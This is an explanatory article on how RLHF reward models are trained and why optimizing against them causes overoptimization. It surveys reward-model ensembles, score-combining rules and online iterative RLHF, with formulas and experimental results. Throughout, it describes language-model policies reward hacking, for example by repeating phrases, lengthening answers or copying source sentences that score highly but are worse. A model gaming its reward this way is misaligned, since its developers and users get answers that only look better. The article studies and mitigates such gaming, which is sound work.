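# Reward-model ensembles and online iterative RLHF

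## How reward models are trained and why optimizing against one goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Most people would struggle to state a formula for a good response, but they can usually pick the better of two. RLHF uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The language model is then trained to write responses that score highly. In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, so in RLHF the policy is the language model.

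A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. A policy that trains against it for long enough moves toward responses whose scores are too high. From then on, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which is called overoptimization or reward hacking. Lambert, in lecture slides for a course on RLHF, describes this as the recurring pattern in RLHF training runs, where the training reward looks good throughout while evaluations on other tasks peak and then decline.

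Two remedies change the reward model itself. One trains an ensemble of reward models and uses their agreement and disagreement. The other, online iterative RLHF, keeps collecting human choices between the current policy's responses and retrains the reward model on those choices.

### From two responses to a score

Preference data is a set of comparisons, in each of which a labeler picks the better of two responses. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave their policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" One response was "A sponge", and another was a confused description of a tornado. A labeler who read both and picked the sponge would produce one comparison. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.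 One practical reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores is that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests.

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability. It is still the standard choice in *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty:

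P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the preference data.

On the riddle, a small reward model in the experiments of Gao and colleagues gave the sponge response a score of 0.23 and the tornado response 0.90. By the formula, those scores imply a 34% chance that a labeler prefers the sponge response. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is 1.08, compared with 0.69 for a reward model that scored both responses equally. A training step would then raise the sponge response's score and lower the tornado response's. Only the difference between scores enters the loss, so the zero point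 is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

### Training the policy against the score

The policy could now simply maximize r, but practitioners normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R = r(response) − β log(π(response) / π₀(response))

Here π is the probability that the current policy assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the policy now gives the tornado answer ten times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is 2.3. With β = 0.1, the reward falls from 0.90 to 0.67, still well above the sponge answer's 0.23. With β = 0.5, it falls to −0.25, below the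 sponge answer's reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

The usual algorithm for this step has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely while limiting how far the policy can move in any one update. This cycle repeats thousands of times.

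Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has an exact form: π₀ times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so that term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. This leaves the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Overoptimization can still occur with DPO. The 2023 paper raised the question, and follow-up work led by Rafailov in 2024 found the same rise and fall.

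### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to optimize against a reward model with no policy training at all: sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n. It is popular in research because n is a clean dial for the amount of optimization, with a simple formula for the divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If u is the share of the policy's possible responses that a given response outscores, then u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n samples. The KL divergence between those two distributions is the expression above. It is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, for n = 16, and 9.43 − 1.00, or about 8.4 nats, for n = 12,500. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7, so large divergences take a lot of computation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues needed roughly 700 GPU-hours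 to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

The formula assumes that the n samples are all different. A policy that always gave the same answer would have zero divergence for any n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence.

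### Measuring overoptimization with a simulated judge

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses at many points during optimization, and using human labelers for this is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true quality, or gold reward. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and used their scores as the proxy reward. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and measured the gold reward at every stage.

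The riddle shows what can happen. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was the sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was the tornado: the proxy reward rose to 0.90 and the gold reward fell to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic (at n = 30,000 the winner was a pothole, and the gold reward recovered to 0.55), but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted

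best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold reward and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is not the penalty strength above). α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how soon errors in the proxy eat up the gain. For best-of-n the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near zero, where it has infinite slope.

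Results improved steadily with reward model size. In reinforcement learning, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Larger policies gained less from optimization because they started out better, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as that of smaller policies. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence, so in these runs it worked much like ending the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it does hold, the penalty limits the damage a bad reward model can do without improving the reward model.

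More data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how α and β depend on its amount. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the attainable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore at best find the top response among those 2M. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that response lies at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. The divergence budget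 should therefore grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm reached 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the steep fall in returns. Taken at face value, the law implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by about 22%. Two features of the experiment limit how far this result generalizes. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, which mixes the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts. All the comparisons also came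 from a fixed starting model. The theory assumes that nobody chooses pairs based on earlier answers, but online collection allows this.

### What a simulated judge can show about people

The basic pattern also appears in experiments with human evaluators. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, people liked them less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. The precise shape of the curves, however, comes only from simulation.

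A gold model also differs from people in ways that probably make the problem look easier. Its labels never contradict each other, whereas the researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. For this reason, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some of their experiments. Gold and proxy models also often have similar architecture and pretraining, so a proxy may imitate a gold model more easily than it could imitate a person.

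The largest omission from the simulated setting is the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarizers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked them, perhaps because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model that predicted those labelers' choices perfectly would still have rewarded copying. The simulated setting cannot reproduce this kind of error because its gold reward is correct by definition, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

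### Too little data, and data from the wrong place

Even with perfect labels, a reward model can be wrong because many scoring functions fit the same preference data about equally well. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models fine-tuned from one base model on the same dataset gave different scores to identical responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both models' scores for the policy rose. After that, the model used for training gave higher rewards than the held-out model, because the policy had begun to exploit quirks in that model's half of the data.

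This kind of doubt is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. It differs from label noise, the disagreement among labelers that remains however much data is collected. If people split evenly between two responses, a perfect reward model gives both the same score, and the next label is still equally likely to favor either one. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for this noise because it predicts probabilities. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, test for the two separately by reversing some training labels to create noise and using samples unlike the training data to create epistemic uncertainty.

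The other source of error is distribution shift. The reward model learns from comparisons of responses that an earlier model wrote, but optimization changes what the policy writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, defines the resulting gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that the starting model writes mostly low-reward responses, so the reward model is least reliable at the high rewards that the policy is optimized to reach.

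Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward in their experiments mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. If the proxy reward were just the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy reward would partly select for noise. With equal variances, the gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy reward, but it would never fall. They give length as an example of how distribution shift could cause the fall. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. This explanation is an interpretation, since they did not measure the effects of noise and distribution shift separately.

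Ensembles mainly address the shortage of data. Their members train on the same comparisons but differ in, say, the random seed, so they tend to agree on a score when the data determine it and disagree otherwise. The trainer can then lower a response's reward when the members disagree, which is called pessimistic scoring. Coste and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one. But an ensemble adds no information about what people want, so if every member has learned that longer responses are better, the members will agree on the wrong scores.

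Fresh comparisons help with the shift because they are drawn from the policy's current responses. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two effects in its error bound. More preference data improves the reward model's fit on its own training distribution, and data closer to the policy's responses reduces the mismatch. The bound does not show how to divide a labeling budget between the two. Gao and colleagues roughly estimate how much repeated retraining could help. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their reinforcement learning formula gains an extra β·d·log k. Four stages would add about 1.4·β·d. The α term, to which they attribute the loss from ordinary noise, does not change. They did not test the estimate's assumptions that α and β are the same in every stage and that distances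 add up.

In practice the two problems overlap, since unfamiliar responses are also the ones on which the data say least.

### Offline, iterated and online RLHF

Reinforcement learning in general makes the same distinction between fixed and fresh data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes offline learning as learning from a static dataset with no further interaction, and lists limited coverage and distribution mismatch as its basic difficulties. An online learner gathers its own data and has to decide which actions are worth trying.

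In offline RLHF, the developer collects all comparisons once, trains the reward model, and then trains the policy. In online RLHF, the developer collects comparisons of the current policy's outputs throughout training. Iterated RLHF is the batched form of online RLHF, in which the developer repeats collection, reward modeling and policy training in separate rounds. Ziegler and colleagues ran a nearly continuous version, retraining the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week.

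Researchers use "offline," "online" and "iterated" inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline, although they alternated between collecting large batches of new comparisons and retraining, which makes it iterated RLHF. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to reproducing the method with open models, uses "online iterative RLHF" for a procedure that also runs in rounds. The important details in each case are which model wrote the responses in the newest comparisons and how far the policy has moved since.

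## Training several reward models and combining their scores

A developer can add an ensemble to any of these schedules because it changes only how responses are scored. The developer trains several reward models instead of one, scores every response with all of them, and combines the scores into a single number that replaces r. Best-of-n or PPO then works as before, including the KL penalty. The developer has to choose how the models will differ, how to make their scores comparable, and how to combine them.

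### Making the members differ

Five identical reward models are no better than one. The benefit of averaging depends on how far the members' errors are independent. If each member's error has variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, then the average of k members has error variance

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With five uncorrelated members, the variance falls to 20% of s². With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 84%, and even a thousand members would not bring it below 80%.

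*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the trained policy. The theorem covers members that are independent draws from one training procedure, such as repeated runs with new seeds. As the number of members n grows, a policy optimized against their average score approaches the policy optimized against the procedure's expected score, and the gap in gold reward between the two shrinks as 1/√n. If the expected score equals the gold reward, that limit is the ideal policy. If the procedure has a systematic bias, say toward long answers, adding members brings the policy closer to one that exploits the bias. The 1/√n rate is also multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. For scores between −1 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the constant's worst-case value is about five billion,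 so the theorem guarantees little about an ensemble of five.

The simplest way to get different ensemble members is to change the random seed. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons with the same settings. The seed changed only the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Even these small differences mattered. In one ensemble, the member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer therefore cannot train five models and rely on validation loss to choose which one to keep. In their experiments, four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

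Ensemble members can also share all their weights except those in small scoring heads, which saves a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* trains such ensembles with a loss term that pulls each head toward its own random starting weights. Where the comparisons do not determine a score, the heads stay near their different starting points, so their scores still differ.

Another option is to train each member on different data. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an ensemble to score short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Each member trained on n comparisons drawn at random, with replacement, from a set of n. The chance that a given comparison is never drawn is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, so each member sees roughly 63% of the distinct comparisons. The spread of the members' scores then approximates how much the scores would change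 if the labelers had compared other clips. However, each member learns from less data, so Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset.

Both approaches use the same pretrained network for every member, so all the members inherit whatever it has learned. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built pretrain ensembles, whose members come from separately pretrained networks. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, each with a different random seed that determined its starting weights and which part of the pretraining text it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

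The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Standard accuracy tests are therefore a poor measure of an ensemble's diversity. Pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning them. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, but others can skip pretraining only if T5 models of this size meet their needs.

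A cheaper way to vary the pretraining is to start from models that different companies have already released. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that the resulting reward models differ even when they are trained on the same preference data. They describe two such models from one developer, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

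They then trained their own pairs of models under identical conditions. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early, leveled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between these models and one based on Alibaba's Qwen. The tests used one-word answers and looked closely at only two groups of values, so they do not show how large such differences are for ordinary responses.

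The members of an ensemble built only on Gemma would probably not disagree about this leaning, whereas those of a mixed ensemble would. But the members of a mixed ensemble are no longer samples from one procedure, and the average of Llama's and Gemma's biases is not guaranteed to match what labelers want. Mixed ensembles can also have shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to exploit the average score of evaluators from four model families.

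### Making the scores comparable

Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0. Response B gets 4.5, 4.0, 3.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The scores for A are close together, while those for B vary widely. A cautious developer who goes by the lowest score would choose A, because its lowest score is 1.9 and B's is 0.2.

Subtracting 10 from both of the first member's scores leaves its training loss unchanged, because it still scores B 2.5 points above A. But the lowest score is now −8.0 for A and −5.5 for B, so the cautious developer switches to B. The first member's score is now always the lowest, so its scores alone determine that choice. The choice by median also reverses, from B to A, because B's median drops from 3.8 to 0.5 while A's stays at 2.0. Only the choice by mean stays the same, because both means fall by 2 and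 B keeps its lead of 0.6.

Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, which, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, can differ from prompt to prompt. This does no harm with a single reward model, because all responses to a prompt share the same zero point. In an ensemble, each model can have a different zero point, which makes the minimum or median of their scores meaningless and distorts the variance.

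Centering each member's scores over a whole dataset removes an offset common to all prompts, but not offsets that vary between prompts. Christiano and colleagues gave every member's output the same mean and standard deviation before averaging, and Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, likewise shifted reward models to a mean of zero after training. Neither step would correct a member that scores all answers 10 points too low on cooking questions and 10 points too high on legal ones.

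Eisenstein and colleagues instead penalize the sum of the two scores in each comparison. The loss to minimize becomes the average of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + η · (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

where η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum, so for a single pair the two do not conflict. Take scores of 7 and 5, which imply an 88% chance that a labeler prefers the first response. With η = 0.01 the penalty is 1.44. Shifting the scores to 1 and −1 leaves the 88% unchanged and removes the penalty entirely. Training every member this way pushes all of them toward the same zero point, the midpoint of the pair. (Eisenstein and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that they maximize, which would reward large sums. *RewardUQ* adds it to a loss that it minimizes, as here.)

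The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists this penalty as an option with an example value of 0.01. The option is off by default, so a developer who trains an ensemble with the standard settings trains it without the penalty.

The penalty does not make the scores fully comparable. If a prompt has many pairs of uneven quality, no set of scores makes every sum zero, and a large η would shrink real differences between scores. On a new prompt, the members may also extrapolate the zero point differently. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not have this problem, because those labels fix the level of the scores as well as the differences between them.

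### The combining rules

For one response, let r₁ to r_k be the members' scores, m their mean and v their variance (the average squared distance from m). Researchers have mostly used five rules for combining the scores. The table applies them to A, B and a third response, C, a bad answer that every member scores too high, at 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
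| Mean | m = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| Minimum (worst case) | lowest score | 1.90 | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | m − √v | 1.94 | 0.75 | 2.94 |
| Mean minus variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λv | 2.00 | 0.88 | 3.00 |

Between A and B, the mean and the median pick B, and the other rules pick A. The mean includes the three high scores for B at full value. The median limits the effect of one or two extreme scores out of five, but three of the five members score B highly, so the median is high too. These two rules reduce the influence of individual errors but don't lower a score because members disagree, while the last three rules are pessimistic.

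Once C is available, the mean and every pessimistic rule pick it. The median still picks B, but only because most members overrate B even more. Pessimism doesn't help against C because the members' agreement looks the same whether they are right or wrong.

The confidence intervals in *RewardUQ* also show this. *RewardUQ* gives each response an interval around its mean score, here one standard deviation in each direction, and counts the ensemble as confident about a pair when the two intervals do not overlap. Combining the ends of the intervals also gives a range for the preference probability. For B against A, the range is 18% to 94%, so the ensemble is very uncertain about which is better. For C against A, the range is 70% to 76%, so the ensemble is confident, but it is wrong. The ranking score that *RewardUQ* uses to compare methods penalizes such confident errors.

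Taking the minimum score is a pessimistic rule that needs no tuning. It avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member of the ensemble doesn't overrate it. But a single member that underrates a good response can make the combined score too low. The minimum also tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

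The effect of the variance penalty's adjustable strength, λ, depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, A beats B only when λ is above 0.17. At λ = 0.1, a value that Coste and colleagues used in some of their PPO runs, B would still win by 2.26 to 2.00. If all the scores were a quarter as large, the threshold would rise to 0.70, and B would win at λ = 0.5. Subtracting a standard deviation instead avoids this dependence on scale, since the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the scores. A developer who copies a value of λ should also check how the source computes the variance. Coste and colleagues divide by k, while *RewardUQ* divides by k − 1, which makes its variance 25% larger for five scores.

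Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well and that the pessimistic rules generally beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives.

Quan replaces these fixed rules with a learned one. Each member of DMoERM is designed to measure a different quality. For role-play, for example, one scores empathy and another scores conversational sense. A small network then learns from further comparisons how to combine the members' internal representations into a single score. A pessimistic rule would make little sense for this ensemble, because an answer can be very empathetic but badly out of character. A spread between the scores for those two qualities reflects a mixed answer rather than a shortage of data.

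### Why lower the score of an uncertain response?

Pessimism is not obviously right. Suppose the members' scores accurately reflected what is known about B, with each score equally likely to be the true one. A developer who wanted the highest expected quality would then use the mean and choose B, since 2.6 is more than 2.0. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty only makes sense if the developer is averse to risk or doubts that the scores accurately reflect what is known.

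There is good reason to distrust high reward-model scores, because selecting for them partly selects for scoring errors. Among 100 equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring one will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. If some responses have larger errors than others, the highest-scoring one will usually come from that group. Training a policy involves the same kind of selection over far more than 100 responses.

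Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, turn this distrust into a formula using robust optimization, which looks for choices that hold up even if one's beliefs are somewhat wrong. Let p be the probability distribution that describes what is known about a response's reward. With an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q in order to make the expected reward low, but pays a price τ for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The robust score is the result of the adversary's best effort:

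r_robust = minimum over Q of [ E_Q(r) + τ · KL(Q‖p) ]

Here E_Q(r) is the average reward under Q. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives

r + τ log(Q(r)/p(r)) = constant

so the adversary's best choice is Q(r) proportional to p(r)·e^(−r/τ). Low rewards become more probable and high rewards less so. To find the resulting score, divide this Q by its total so that the probabilities sum to one, and put it back into the expression above. The two terms that contain E_Q(r) cancel, which leaves

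r_robust = −τ log E_p(e^(−r/τ))

If p is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then E_p(e^(−r/τ)) equals e^(−m/τ + v/(2τ²)), and the formula reduces to

r_robust = m − v/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1. If the penalty for deviating from p is very large, the adversary keeps p and the robust score is the mean. If the penalty is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, so the robust score is the minimum.

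For response B with τ = 1, the adversary shifts 96% of the probability onto the two members with low scores. The exact formula gives 1.22, and the normal approximation gives the 0.88 in the table. Both are below A's 2.00, so A is chosen either way.

However, the approximation can fall below every member's score. For B, whose lowest score is 0.2, this happens once λ exceeds 0.70. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a result. It can happen at ordinary settings too. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so λ = 0.5 gives 1.0, which is below the minimum of 2. This is because an unusually high score raises the penalty just as an unusually low one does. The exact formula gives 2.22 for these scores and can never fall below the minimum.

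Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest avoiding the need to tune λ by setting τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty in policy training. They acknowledge that the two values serve different purposes and need not be equal, and existing experiments give a reason to set them separately. The best PPO runs that Coste and colleagues report for the variance penalty combined a KL penalty of 0.01 with λ = 0.5. The suggested rule would have set λ to 50 and subtracted 172 points from response B's score. Hahami and colleagues did not run experiments, so only their derivation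 supports this default.

The derivation shows that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty solve the same problem but differ in how freely the adversary can deviate from p. However, it takes p as given. For response C, p is a narrow peak around 3.0 that gives C's true low reward no probability, so the adversary can't choose a Q that includes that reward unless deviating from p carries no penalty.

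### When to be optimistic

The same paper derives an optimistic counterpart:

r_optimistic = τ log E_p(e^(r/τ))

which for a normal distribution is m + v/(2τ). It follows from assuming that a response with reward r is "optimal" with a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), and then averaging that probability over what is not known about r. Because the exponential function grows ever more steeply, a chance of a very high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a low one. Hahami and colleagues present this version as appropriate when there is no concern about robustness.

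That condition rarely holds when the developer trains a policy against a fixed ensemble. An overrated response earns a high reward every time the policy produces it, and nobody corrects the error. When the developer is collecting new comparisons, however, showing labelers an overrated response uses only one label, and that label helps to correct the mistake. If the response turns out to be as good as the most favorable members predicted, the developer keeps a good response that a pessimistic rule would have discarded. *RewardUQ* accordingly lists both bonuses and penalties for uncertain responses among the uses of reward uncertainty.

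With τ = 1, the optimistic scores are 2.00 for A, 3.65 for B and 3.00 for C. B would go to the labelers first, and their judgments would show which group of reward models was more accurate. A developer can train the policy on a pessimistic score and use an optimistic one to choose which responses to have labeled. The optimistic bonus barely raises C's score, because the reward models agree on it. The developer would discover the error in C's score only by also having labelers compare the responses that the policy now favors.

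## What ensembles fix and which errors they leave

An ensemble can protect a policy only from errors that its members do not share. How much it helps therefore depends on how many of a reward model's errors are unique to it, which only experiments can determine. Two groups ran the first systematic experiments in late 2023. Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic scoring practically eliminates overoptimization. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

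### Ensembles against a simulated judge

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' simulated-judge experiment with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The main experiments used ensembles of five proxies, each with only 44 million parameters. One set of experiments used the gold model's labels unchanged, and another flipped a quarter of them.

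Under best-of-n with n = 12,500, the ensembles ended with about 30% more gold reward than the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% more when they were noisy. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce any overoptimization within 8.4 nats, so the ensembles had little to prevent. With noisy labels, the gold reward rose and then fell under the mean rule, but did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty.

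The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the zero point of the gold model's scale, which is arbitrary. Win rates don't depend on it. With noisy labels, the variance penalty's choice had a higher gold reward than a single model's choice on 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. The mean rule's win rate was also 58%, even though its gold reward had passed its peak.

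PPO is the harder test because it moves the policy much further. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and its policy ended with a clearly lower gold reward.

If the policy has made a response a hundred times more likely than the starting model did, a KL penalty of 0.2 takes 0.92 off its reward, and one of 0.01 takes off 0.05. The KL penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, whereas the variance penalty applies only where the members disagree, so the policy can keep a change that all five members score highly. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 PPO steps with a KL penalty of 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best.

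They also tracked how much the members disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, and by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. This fits the idea that the mean rule lets a policy drift toward responses that some members overrate. The small rise under the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty directly rewards the policy for finding responses on which the members agree, including ones they all overrate.

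Ensembles still outperformed single reward models as the reward models grew. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the variance penalty's win rate against single models was 61% for reward models of 7 million parameters, 58% at 44 million and 74% at 1.3 billion, nearly the size of the policy. Under PPO it was 59%, 63% and 63%. The mean rule did almost as well under best-of-n, with 72% at the largest size, but did worse under PPO, with 51% at the smallest size and 56% at the largest. Ensembles also improved on single models at every amount of training data that Coste and colleagues tried, so a developer can combine them with more data or a larger reward model.

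The sample answers give some idea of these gains. One prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then kept repeating that it is a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided most of this repetition, which is a typical symptom of overoptimization, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The penalty could hardly correct that error, because reward models this small probably do not contain the airport's location.

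### Ensembles trained on human comparisons

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for all three tasks they studied: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without adding unsupported claims. They trained the 25 reward models of each size on human comparisons for the first two tasks and on labels of whether one text supports another for the third.

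Human comparison data has no gold model, so the group used two substitute judges. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble members. It predicted held-out human choices between Reddit summaries with 79.5% accuracy, against 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter members. The other was a large version of Google's PaLM 2, which had not trained on these comparisons and picked the better of two responses.

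The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged on outputs optimized against one of them. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its picks beat the average summary by 2.21 points on its own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models that shared its pretraining but had a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points when scored by those with different pretraining. Judged by the 1.68 figure, about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that did the picking or to its pretraining. Scoring with models that shared its pretraining revealed less than half of that excess.

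As PPO training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak. The rankings differed most between models with different pretraining.

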